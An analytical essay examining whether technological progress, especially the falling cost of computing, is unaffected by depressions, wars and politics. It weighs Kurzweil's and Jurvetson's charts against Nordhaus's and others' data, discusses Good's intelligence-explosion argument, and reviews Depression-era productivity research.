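# Is the pace of technological change independent of economic and political conditions, and would a steady pace lead to an intelligence explosion?

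## What is claimed, and who claims it?

Technological change is improvement in what people can make and do with given resources. Most economists treat invention as something people pay for, so they expect its pace to depend on money, demand and government policy. Another view, popular among technologists, is that technology, and above all computing, has improved along a smooth curve unaffected by depressions, wars and politics. Some people who hold this view extend the curve into the future, predict machines that outthink people, and expect an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

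Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, said in an October 2009 talk, Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, that the pace of human innovation "continues unabated and is exogenous to the economy", meaning roughly that it comes from outside the economy. He showed a chart of the price-performance of computing, measured as the calculations per second that $1,000, corrected for inflation, buys. Each dot stood for the best machine of its day. He told the audience that the Great Depression, the recessions and both world wars had made no meaningful difference to the chart's path. His only other evidence, given during a recession, was that university laboratories were booming, which is an impression and not a measurement. He still called the growth of computing exogenous to the economy in 2024, when he extended the chart to cover 128 years.

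The chart came from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who makes the same claim about computing. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described a trillion-fold gain per dollar over a century, with no visible effect from the Depression, the world wars or the Cold War. His earlier statement about slumps is about economic output. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he models recessions as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. Even if he is right, this lends little support to his claim about computing, because output can fall or recover without technical knowledge doing the same. A steel mill that stands idle from 1932 to 1937 loses sales, but the knowledge of how to make steel remains. Output could also recover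 in full after a slump that had permanently set some line of research back five years.

Economists who want to separate technology from output often start with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, the stock of machines and buildings by 4 percent and hours of work by 1 percent, with capital earning 30 percent of income and labour 70 percent. The extra capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of growth and the extra labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which leaves 1.1 points for TFP. Because TFP is what remains, it includes every error in the other terms. If firms keep their staff and machines through a slump but run them at half speed, measured TFP falls even though no knowledge has been lost. TFP also misses inventions not yet in use and quality gains that price statistics overlook, and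 a large advance in computing will hardly change it while computers make up a small share of the economy.

### Steady, accelerating, or independent

Much of the computing chart's persuasive force comes from its logarithmic vertical axis. Equal distances on this axis stand for equal multiples rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. If computing speed per dollar goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years, the chart shows a straight line. The series 1, 2, 8, 64 bends upward, and the series 1, 2, 3, 4 flattens out. The slope therefore shows the rate of technological change, which here means the percentage by which a stated measure improves in a year. Acceleration means that this percentage rises.

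A logarithmic axis also makes setbacks look smaller. On Jurvetson's 2024 version, each gridline marks a value a hundred times the one below it. If a slump cut computing per dollar to half of what it would otherwise have been, the dots would sit lower by only about 15 percent of the gap between two gridlines, and few viewers would notice that because the dots are scattered.

People who cite the chart tend not to separate the independence claim, that economic and political conditions do not cause the rate to change, from two other claims: that the rate has been steady, and that the rate has itself risen steadily.

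Kurzweil has claimed both that computing power grows at a steady exponential rate and that the rate itself is rising, which can't both be true over the same period. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) he recalled plotting computers on a logarithmic chart, expecting a straight line and finding "another exponential". He said computing power had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two in the middle and every year at the end. These are annual growth rates of about 26, 41 and 100 percent. On the radio programme Science Friday, discussing his 2024 book, he called the same measure "a straight line on a logarithmic graph" and said this was why his forecasts had succeeded. A remark in a radio interview is limited evidence, and a gentle curve can look like a straight line (Jurvetson, in the 2009 talk, called it "slightly upticking"). Still, over thirty years,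 doubling every three years multiplies computing power about a thousandfold, while doubling every year multiplies it about a billionfold.

The independence claim is a causal claim about what would have happened under other conditions, so a curve alone cannot settle it. Suppose progress in a field depends entirely on money, and firms happen to raise their research budgets by the same percentage every year. The chart will show a straight line, but cutting the budgets would bend it at once. Similarly, a war might shift funding from civilian laboratories to military ones and leave the overall pace about the same. A technology could also advance irregularly, through lucky discoveries, and still be independent of the economy.

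Growth theorists call progress exogenous if it comes with the passage of time, however much anyone spends, and endogenous if it responds to effort, money or demand. Suppose a technology at level 100 improves by 10 percent a year while 1,000 researchers work on it, and then 500 of them leave. Next year's level is still 110 if progress is exogenous, but 105 if it is endogenous and proportional to staff. Many growth models treat technology as exogenous only because the economist wants to study something else, such as saving, so the assumption's use in textbooks is not evidence that it is true. Kurzweil's own 2005 model isn't purely exogenous. He attributes the rise in the rate of progress to growing resources for computation, and if more resources speed up the work, a slump deep enough to cut them should slow it down.

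"Not affected" can also mean several things. The table shows an imaginary technology that starts at 1 and doubles every two years until a shock hits in year 10.

| What the shock does | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Stops progress for four years, after which progress catches up completely | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Stops progress for four years, after which the old rate resumes | 32 | 256 | 8,192 |
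| Lengthens the doubling time to four years for good | 32 | 181 | 1,024 |

If a technology that doubles every two years loses four years of progress and never catches up, it stays at a quarter of the level it would otherwise have had, even though it then grows as fast as before. Economists call this a level effect. On a logarithmic chart, it appears as a second line parallel to the first. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate, which makes the gap keep widening. Finding the same slope before and after a depression is some evidence against a growth effect but no evidence against a delay.

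A chart of the best machine in the world can stay smooth while one country after another loses the lead, as long as someone else continues the work. The chart can therefore help show whether worldwide conditions change the worldwide rate, but it provides very little evidence about whether a slump or a law in one country slows the work done there.

### Older laws of progress

The American historian Henry Adams proposed something similar a century before Kurzweil, in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography that he dated 1904. His measure was the power that the world got from coal, which he estimated had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. To check this, he started with the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every ten years going back. This gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

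A doubling every ten years is a steady rate, about 7 percent a year. Adams got acceleration only by going back to centuries for which he had no figures. He suggested a doubling time of fifty years, or twenty-five, for the eighteenth century and said the choice mattered little until one admitted the acceleration itself. He was assuming the acceleration, and he more or less acknowledged this by opening the chapter with the concession that "images are not arguments". He also suggested a "formula of squares", in which each century's attraction is the square of the previous century's. Taken literally, this rule gives 2, 4, 16, 256, so the exponent doubles every century. Kurzweil later found the same pattern of growth in computing.

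Adams was more certain than his evidence allowed that the pace of technological change is independent of economic and political conditions. He wrote that a law of acceleration "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man". He didn't test this against any particular war or slump, and coal was a poor choice for testing it, since people burn more coal when trade is good. He also noticed that the number of minds pursuing new forces had grown from scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. He took this as a sign of how strongly the forces attracted people, but an economist would see a growing research effort that might explain the acceleration.

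Bernal and Mackay's *Towards a Science of Science* (1966) names Adams alongside Derek de Solla Price, the physicist and historian of science who gave such claims a statistical basis. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, Price (1951) counted the papers listed in *Physics Abstracts* from 1900 onwards. Between the wars, the running total followed an exponential curve very closely, doubling every ten or eleven years. But he limited this finding to "normal times". The wars prevented more physics papers than their stimulus added, and he drew parallel curves to show the loss. In the narrower field of determinants and matrices, he saw no disturbance from the First World War and a gap equal to about three years from the Second. This is the delay without catch-up in the table above.

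*Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) made the claim in more sweeping terms. It described nearly three centuries of doubling every 10 to 15 years, with a regularity that "seems to transcend quite large social, political and economic changes". The two papers conflict less than their wording suggests, because a three-year gap barely shows in a series of about three hundred years. The 1965 claim is also about the world as a whole. Price thought that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950, but that developing countries could keep the world total growing at the old rate.

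Price also offered a mechanism. An average paper attracts about one citation a year, and it takes about twelve citations to make a new paper, so the literature grows by a twelfth, or 8 percent, annually. This growth seems to need no help from the economy, but Price had reasoned in 1951 that the number of papers in a year is proportional to the number of researchers, who have to be paid.

Price comes closest to testing the effect of political conditions in *The Chicago lectures; Derek J. de Solla Price, part 2*, where he mentions that federal money replaced private and university money in American research without changing the growth of publication in the fields considered. The source of funding may therefore not matter much, though whether the amount matters is a separate question. Price also didn't think the growth could last. In a 1963 line quoted in Today in Science History's *Science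 Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, he joked that another hundredfold increase would require two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He was also counting papers and people, and doubling the number of papers need not double anything that technology can do.

### The intelligence explosion, and what hangs on the claim

None of these curves contains an intelligence explosion, an idea that comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good argued that once people have a good enough machine, they can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. The better-known version is in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes at length in *Technological Singularity*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far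 surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

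Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. The missed date doesn't refute his argument, which only describes what would follow if such a machine existed. The argument doesn't require earlier progress to have been steady or independent of the economy. It does depend on successive improvements not becoming too hard too quickly, which Good skips over when he writes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

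Some forecasts combine Kurzweil's trend with Good's feedback. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* recounts how Kurzweil came to see falling computing costs as leading rapidly to the explosion that Good foresaw. In 2005 he predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy what he estimated to be the processing power of a human brain. If the independence claim is true, a forecaster can read such a date off the chart without predicting recessions, wars or export controls. Otherwise, every date for advanced AI depends on a forecast of budgets and politics, usually an unstated one.

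The same goes for attempts to slow AI down. If no condition can change the worldwide rate, then a moratorium affects only who builds the machines, and Adams was right that resistance is "futile and fatal". If conditions in one country affect progress there but not the world total, a national ban moves the work abroad, and a treaty might do more. But the slumps and wars on the chart were not attempts to stop computing, and some of the early machines were built for war. Even if none of those events had slowed computing, that wouldn't show that a deliberate, worldwide restriction must fail. The length of the delay a restriction could cause again depends on which row of the table applies. A four-year stop with full catch-up leaves no delay by year 20, and one without catch-up leaves a delay of four years. Halving the rate from year 10 causes a delay of five years by year 20 and ten by year 30.

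## Has the cost of computing fallen at a steady rate since 1890?

The cost of computing has not fallen at a steady rate since 1890. The amount of computing a dollar buys rose slowly before the Second World War and then began doubling every year or two, though growth slowed in at least one later decade. Kurzweil's and Jurvetson's charts look smoother than this, partly because of which machines they include and partly because of how they scale the axis.

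### How to chart a century of computers

The best-known charts of the cost of computing share much of their data. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec plotted 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 by how many million instructions per second $1,000 of computer delivered. The sources Kurzweil lists for his chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, include Moravec's data, museum timelines, magazine articles and an account of the US Army's early computers. Jurvetson added newer machines to Kurzweil's chart. The agreement between the three charts is therefore weak confirmation, since a mistake about one early calculator could appear in all of them.

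Such a chart compares machines that did very different things. One dot on Jurvetson's chart is a machine used in the 1890 US census. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) describes the tabulator that Herman Hollerith supplied for that census. It could count people in categories but could not subtract, multiply or divide. In a government test, it processed 10,491 punched cards in five and a half hours, about one every two seconds. The number of "calculations" to count for each card is a matter of judgement.

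Moravec measured a machine's computing power by estimating how much information it handles in an average operation and dividing by the time the operation takes. The information depends on the size of the machine's memory and the length of the numbers it works with. The time averages seven additions and one multiplication. A clerk who needs 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them takes (7 × 7 + 80) / 8, or about 16 seconds, per operation. The measure works for nearly every computer since 1940, but it ignores software and most of what a modern machine does.

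Prices are also hard to compare. The wartime code-breaking machine on Jurvetson's chart was not for sale, so its price has to be an estimate of what it cost to build. Moravec and Kurzweil measure the computing power that $1,000 buys, while Nordhaus spread the cost of each machine over its working life, at 2,000 hours a year, and added running costs where he could. A machine that is cheap to buy but needs many technicians therefore looks better on the first measure than on the second. The fastest machines are often poor value. By Nordhaus's figures, an IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of raw speed as a Dell personal computer did in 2004.

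Jurvetson leaves thousands of lesser machines off his chart, which smooths the curve. Suppose the best new machines of four successive years deliver 10, 4, 6 and 40 calculations per second for the same money. A chart of all four would show a sharp fall and then a recovery, but a chart of record-holders would show only the 10 and the 40, which suggests a steady doubling every 18 months. Moravec's chart includes ordinary machines, so its points are more scattered. He thought the scatter narrowed in the 1990s because competition was driving out poor machines faster.

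*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) still uses record-holders, for the decent reason that historical data are incomplete and it is easier to find the best machine of a period than to find all of them. A halt in progress would show up as a stretch with no new records, but only where records normally come close together. Nordhaus found 32 calculating technologies from before 1940 and considered his price and performance data reasonably reliable for 12 of them. Twelve technologies over the 90 years from 1850 average one every seven or eight years, so a five-year halt would look like an ordinary gap.

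### The break around 1944

Moravec's own caption rules out a steady rate. He wrote that calculation became a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940, which is about ten doublings, or one every four years. Between 1940 and 1980, he wrote, computing improved a millionfold, which is about twenty doublings, or one every two years. He dated this change in pace to "the appearance of electronic computers during the war". For the 1990s he gave a thousandfold gain per decade, or about one doubling a year.

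Nordhaus gives a much fuller account, with data on 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. He estimated the cost of a standard amount of computing on each device. Over the whole period, that cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation. He tested whether a single trend could fit the entire record and found that it could not. The trend most likely broke in 1944, although the data could not firmly rule out nearby years. He also estimated a separate rate for each decade after the war. The table converts his logarithmic rates into ordinary yearly percentages.

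| Period | Yearly fall in the real cost of computing | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | under 1% (not distinguishable from zero) | no clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

In the post-war column, progress slowed for thirty years, sped up abruptly and then eased a little, so the rate was neither steady nor steadily rising. Nordhaus compared typical machines by decade and placed the slowdown somewhere in the 1960s and 1970s, but he could not work out its exact timing or its cause. The slow decade in his regression overlaps with oil shocks and recessions, but the overlap alone does not show that they caused the slowdown.

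Nordhaus and Moravec disagree most about the years before World War II. Moravec estimates a thousandfold gain by 1940, while Nordhaus estimates perhaps a tenfold gain from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Even if all of Nordhaus's gain came after 1900, that would be one doubling every twelve years. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the end date. Electrical relay machines appear in Nordhaus's data from 1939, and a chart that counts an early one as "1940" will show a much steeper pre-war climb than a chart that stops at the desk calculators people were actually using. They also measured different things, since Nordhaus relied mainly on the speed of addition for the early machines.

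This disagreement matters for the independence claim. If Nordhaus is right, computing before 1940 was improving by around 3 percent a year by his estimate, about the same pace as the rest of the economy. The First World War and the Depression then had no exceptional trend to interrupt, so a chart showing steady progress through both is weak evidence for independence. However, the early data are poor, and Nordhaus himself says that estimates of a single early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three.

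Nordhaus had to switch measures of computing power along the way, from addition speed to more general formulas to modern test programs, so the break could be an artifact of measurement. To check, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, applied directly to the results, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion in Nordhaus's linked index. That 15 percent difference is tiny next to a gain that large, so switching measures evidently did not produce it, though the test does not check the years in between.

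The exact rate for any recent decade is less certain. Office tests from the magazine *PC World* implied that performance per dollar grew by 68 percent a year between 1992 and 2002, while Nordhaus's index implied 86 percent, a gap that compounds to a factor of nearly three over ten years. Official price statistics differ more from Nordhaus's index. The US government's index for personal computers implies that their quality-adjusted price halved about every 2.4 years between 1990 and 2004, roughly twice the halving time Nordhaus found for the cost of computing power over most of the same period.

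Nordhaus suggests two reasons. Government statisticians adjusted prices for a computer's components without measuring how fast it ran, and buyers were paying for more than calculation. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809. The processor accounted for $218 of that, and the rest paid for the disk, case, software and other items, whose prices were probably falling more slowly. People buying a useful computer and people buying raw arithmetic therefore saw different rates of technological change, and both rates were real.

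Nordhaus points out that the last three decades of his series come largely from one type of processor, in a fairly stable industry, "in the world's most stable country". He found this interesting for students of industry, but it also makes those decades a weak test of how shocks affect the trend, because they included few severe ones.

### Steady acceleration, or a few changes of pace?

Kurzweil does not need a straight line, since his formal model has the rate itself rising. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he fitted the twentieth-century data with a formula for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

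log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

In 1900 the exponent on 3.4 is zero, so log₁₀ S is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 bought a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the exponent is one, so log₁₀ S is 9.4, and $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The formula implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, each a little longer than the three, two and one years that Kurzweil gives in the text.

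The formula's only input is the date, so a good fit cannot show that research budgets, wars or computer sales are irrelevant.

Nagy and colleagues tested the shape of the curve more carefully. They used six measures: how much data fits in a given volume, how fast a cable carries data, how fast a machine calculates, and the same three adjusted for cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee, who had collected the data, had fitted each series with a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

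The new test added one number, λ, that lets the line bend. The doubling time is constant if λ is zero and shrinks by the same amount every year if λ is negative. Suppose the doubling time was four years in 1900 and lost three months every decade. It would reach zero in 2060, when performance would become infinite. That is physically impossible, so such a trend has to break down before then. In all six series, λ was negative by more than chance would explain, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the constant rate.

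The paper compared three possible replacements: the curve just described, Kurzweil's formula (growth at an exponentially rising rate) and two straight lines joined at a break. After a penalty for extra parameters, the two straight lines scored better than the first curve on five of six measures, while Kurzweil's formula scored worse than the first curve on four. But the differences were too small to show which was best. The curves nearly coincide over the period with data but diverge widely beyond it. The estimated dates of infinite performance were so uncertain that the paper treats them as meaningless for forecasting.

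So a rate that rose smoothly for a century fits the record about as well as one that jumped once. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's fair objection to the second reading, that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They tried to avoid this problem by letting a computer choose the date of the break, and even then, unlike Nordhaus, they declined to treat it as a technological revolution. They also expected a two-line model to forecast badly, because if the pace changed once, it could change again. That is a good reason not to extrapolate from the second line, but not a reason to think that the pace didn't change. Anyone relying on Kurzweil's smooth curve also has to assume that there will be no such change in future.

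### How much the chart can hide

Jurvetson's 2024 chart shows a 10²¹-fold gain over 128 years, which is on average a tenfold gain about every six years. If all progress in computing had stopped worldwide for six years, as long as the Second World War lasted, and then resumed at the old rate without catching up, every later dot would be at a tenth of its actual value. The gridlines are a hundredfold apart, so those dots would be lower by only half the space between gridlines, which is less than 5 percent of the chart's height.

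That calculation uses the average pace, but the pace was slower before the war. At Moravec's rate of one doubling every four years, a six-year halt in the 1930s would have lowered the later points on the chart by a factor of 2.8, or about 2 percent of its height. That is less than the threefold disagreement over how fast some of the early machines were, and the drop would be even smaller at Nordhaus's pre-war rate. A recent halt would be much easier to detect, because at one doubling a year, six lost years would lower the points by a factor of 64, nearly a whole gridline. The chart is therefore least informative about the Depression, which Jurvetson and Kurzweil like to cite.

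The slowdown between 1975 and 1985 is a real example of this. By Nordhaus's estimates, if the cost of computing had kept falling as fast as in the previous decade, computing in 1985 would have cost less than a quarter of what it did. A computer company would have noticed this shortfall, but it takes up about a third of the space between two gridlines on Jurvetson's chart.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticized this kind of smoothing in the history of chips. He wrote in the abstract that, as the law spread, "some of the kinks in historical evolution have been eliminated". Moore's law was originally the observation by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Tuomi argued that people had stretched a statement about manufacturing costs to cover processor speed, the economics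 of computing and even social development. He also thought chips had developed under very special economic conditions, which is close to the opposite of the independence claim.

Writers disagree about how fast Moore said transistor counts would double. Nordhaus says Moore forecast in 1975 that they would double every 18 months. Nagy and colleagues give two years, as does Jurvetson, who says Moore never gave the 18-month figure. Over forty years, the two rates lead to transistor counts that differ by a factor of about a hundred.

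Kurzweil called one of his charts *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* because he sees chips as the fifth in a series of technologies that began with electromechanical machines, each taking over as the last one reached its limits. He measures calculations per dollar, so his claim doesn't depend on transistor counts following Moore's schedule. This is a good reply to critics who think the end of Moore's law would end progress in computing, but it doesn't address the kinks. Joining five technologies into one line also gives the person drawing it more freedom to choose which machines to include.

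Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, classed Moore's law as a "non-causal model", one that extends a pattern without identifying its cause. They proposed testing such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, and found it hard to think of any reliable way of breaking Moore's law as long as technological civilisation survived. This somewhat supports the idea that the trend is robust, but it rests on what three authors could imagine. They also allowed that the law might need a free market, which is an economic and political condition.

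### Computing since 2006

Nordhaus's data stop in 2006, and later figures depend heavily on what counts as a calculation. For example, an earlier version of Jurvetson's chart, covering about 125 years, showed a gain of 10¹⁹, and the 2024 version shows 10²¹. Three more years seem to have brought a hundredfold improvement, which should take between six and seven years even at one doubling a year. Rounding may account for some of this. Also, the dot at the top right of the 2024 version is a forecast of how a chip will perform in 2026, and the chip is from Mythic, a company in which Jurvetson has invested.

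Number formats may also account for some of it. A chip can store a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, or in 8 bits, which allows only 256 different values. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement, so a chip of a given size can process many more of them per second. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, often work well with short numbers, and makers have designed recent chips around them. This is a real improvement for AI, but an 8-bit multiplication in 2024 is less work than a 32-bit one in 1990, so a chart that counts them equally exaggerates the gain.

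The trend is much slower when the number format is held fixed, at least for graphics cards, the consumer version of the chips used for AI. Nvidia's GTX 580 went on sale in November 2010 at $499 and could perform about 1.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Its RTX 4090, from October 2022, cost $1,599 and could perform about 83 trillion. After inflation, performance per dollar rose about 22-fold in twelve years, doubling every 2.7 years. The RTX 5090, from January 2025, performs about 105 trillion for $1,999, an improvement in performance per dollar of less than a tenth in over two years.

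Between the last two cards, Nvidia's headline figure for AI work rose from 1,321 to 3,352 trillion operations per second, a factor of about 2.5. But Nvidia counted 8-bit operations for the older card and 4-bit operations for the newer one. Halving the length of the numbers accounts for a factor of two. The remaining gain is 27 percent, the same as for 32-bit operations, and the price rose by 25 percent.

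Three cards from one company, at list prices that many buyers could not get, are weak evidence. Still, a doubling time of 2.7 years is much longer than the one year that Jurvetson claims for the past 35 years. Economic conditions may not have caused the slower pace, since transistors also get physically harder to shrink.

Kurzweil forecast in 2005 that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. The RTX 4090, one of the same cards, allows a rough test because its price comes to about $1,050 in 2005 dollars. It falls short of the forecast by a factor of about 125 at 32 bits and by a factor of eight on Nvidia's headline 8-bit figure, even before counting the cost of the rest of the computer. Kurzweil did not say how many bits each number would have, so the size of the miss is debatable, but he was too optimistic by either measure.

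This miss doesn't make Kurzweil a poor forecaster in general. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and found them surprisingly good, although his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. But a date read off an accelerating curve depends heavily on the acceleration. Kurzweil's 2005 appendix also gives an estimate of the brain's processing power that is a thousand times higher, at 10¹⁹ calculations per second. His formula reaches that level for $1,000 in about 2031, only eight years after the lower one. At one doubling every 2.7 years, the same thousandfold gain takes 27 years.

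## Do depressions and recessions slow technological progress?

Depressions and recessions can slow technological progress, but even the Great Depression did not slow it much in the United States. American productivity grew faster between 1929 and 1941 than in the booming 1920s, even though bank failures caused many independent inventors to stop patenting. In ordinary recessions, companies spend less on research and probably take longer to adopt new methods, but the resulting delays are short.

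We can't tell from the computing record whether depressions and recessions slow technological progress, because by Nordhaus's figures machines improved so slowly before 1940 that there was little progress for the Depression to slow. Economic historians instead use broader measures, mainly TFP, patents and the number of people working in research.

### The 1930s in the productivity figures

Field (2003) argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any other period of similar length. He claimed that businesses adopted new methods unusually fast, and that inventors added to a stock of unused techniques that later contributed to growth in the 1950s and 1960s.

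Field's case depends on the choice of years. John Kendrick, who compiled the standard productivity series in 1961, had found that TFP grew by 2 percent a year from 1919 to 1929 and by only 1.6 percent from 1929 to 1937. But American unemployment was 14.3 percent in 1937, compared with 3.2 percent in 1929. Since idle capacity lowers measured TFP, Field ended the period in 1941 instead, when unemployment was 9.9 percent. In Kendrick's data, TFP then grew by 2.27 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 1.97 percent in the 1920s. Over twelve years, the first rate raises output from the same inputs by 31 percent and the second by 26 percent.

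The choice of years can greatly affect the measured rate of progress. Suppose technology improves by 2 percent a year for twenty years, but a slump in year 10 makes measured TFP 5 percent too low in that year. Measured growth will be 1.5 percent a year in the first decade and 2.5 percent in the second.

The United States was already rearming in 1941, so military production might explain some of the gain. Field replies that military spending was only about 5 percent of national output that year, and that wartime lessons therefore had little time to reach civilian firms. Other economists had explained the productivity of the 1930s without new technology. If employers laid off their least skilled workers, or if the worst factories closed, average productivity would rise. Field answers that much of this would have reversed by 1941, when the economy was close to full employment. This answer is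 more convincing for workers, most of whom had found jobs again, than for factories that never reopened.

The gains were very uneven. The table shows yearly TFP growth as Field reports or calculates it. The manufacturing figures come from Field (2018), *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*.

| Part of the US economy | 1919–1929 | 1929–1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Private domestic economy | 1.97% | 2.27% |
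| Electric utilities | 2.51% | 5.55% |
| Railroads | 1.63% | 2.91% |
| Telephone | 1.60% | 2.01% |
| Manufacturing | 5.12% | 3.25% |

Progress in manufacturing slowed by more than a third during the Depression decade, to 3.25 percent a year, which was still fast by later standards. Progress elsewhere more than made up for the slowdown. Railroads had almost no money for new equipment, but they reorganized and got more out of what they had. Road transport benefited from public works, as the stock of streets and highways rose from 6.5 percent of the value of private fixed capital in 1929 to 10.7 percent in 1941. The progress in road transport therefore depended on a political condition, government spending.

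Field attributes some of the rest to luck. He thinks that advances in chemicals, aviation, electrical machinery and long-distance communication happened "largely independently of the Depression", which is about as close as an economic historian comes to Jurvetson's view. But companies were also greatly expanding their research. They founded an average of 73 laboratories a year from 1929 to 1936, up from 66 a year from 1919 to 1928. The number of scientists and engineers in industrial research grew by 73 percent between 1929 and 1933, while employers were cutting almost every other kind of job. By 1940 it had reached 27,777, more than four times the 1929 figure. The 1930s therefore show that technology can advance quickly during a severe slump, but since research budgets were growing, they don't show that it can do so without money.

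### A dispute over first place

Later work has lowered Field's estimate. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, point out that Kendrick made too little allowance for education. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 in high school rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938. An hour of work by a better-educated clerk counts as more labour input, so less of the growth in output is attributed to TFP. Bakker and colleagues also measured capital by the services it provided rather than by its total value. With both changes, they estimate that TFP grew by 1.86 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 1.98 percent from 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 percent from 1960 to 1973.

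So the 1930s no longer rank first in TFP growth, unless one accepts an adjustment that Field made in later work. He estimated that each extra percentage point of unemployment goes with a fall of about 0.9 percent in measured TFP. Unemployment was 6.1 points higher in 1941 than in 1948, so he reasoned that TFP in 1941 would have been 5.6 percent higher at full employment. Spread over twelve years, this adds almost half a percentage point to the yearly growth rate. Bakker and colleagues reject the adjustment, partly because factory wages rose by 10.6 percent in 1941, which suggests that employers were already short of workers.

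The ranking hardly matters to whether the Depression slowed technology, because Bakker and colleagues still find faster TFP growth in 1929–41 than in any of the earlier periods they studied, which go back to 1899. They confirm, though, that manufacturing did much better in the 1920s.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has dated the peak in productivity growth differently at different times. *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870* (1999) dated it to 1928–50, and suggested that slow growth might be normal and that economists should explain the fast growth in between. His 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, moved the peak to the 1940s, when total factor productivity grew by about 3.4 percent a year, up from 1.8 percent in the 1930s. According to a review published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Gordon holds that the Depression and the Second World War led to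 the most prolific period of innovation. If so, these conditions greatly sped up technological progress, the opposite of what most people would expect.

Field objects to Gordon's use of census years as endpoints. Almost 15 percent of the labour force was unemployed in 1940, so using that year as a boundary makes the 1930s look worse and the 1940s look better, as in the example above. By Field's arithmetic, output grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, and growth in labour and capital accounts for about 1.67 points of that, which leaves at most 2.63 points for TFP, well short of 3.4. The same method gives TFP growth of 2.80 percent a year for 1929–41. That figure may be too high, because it uses a newer output series that Bakker and colleagues distrust for years when prices swung sharply, but the objection to using 1940 as a boundary doesn't depend on it.

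### Bank failures and inventors

National productivity figures may not show a lot of the damage to particular people and places. Most banks lent locally, and in the early 1930s some American towns lost most of their banks while others nearby lost few. Economists can therefore compare inventors in the two groups of towns.

*Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (2014), by Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas, examines companies with research laboratories. Where local banks were in more trouble, these companies produced fewer patents, and other inventors made less use of those patents. The damage was greatest in industries that needed a lot of capital. But enough research-intensive companies were in areas with healthier banks, or in industries that needed less capital, to limit the national effect. Nanda and Nicholas saw this as one reason why the banking collapse did fairly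 little harm to American technology.

Independent inventors were much more exposed. They produced more patents than any other group at the time and often depended on local investors. In *Crisis Innovation*, Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti compared counties with different amounts of bank distress, before and after the crisis.

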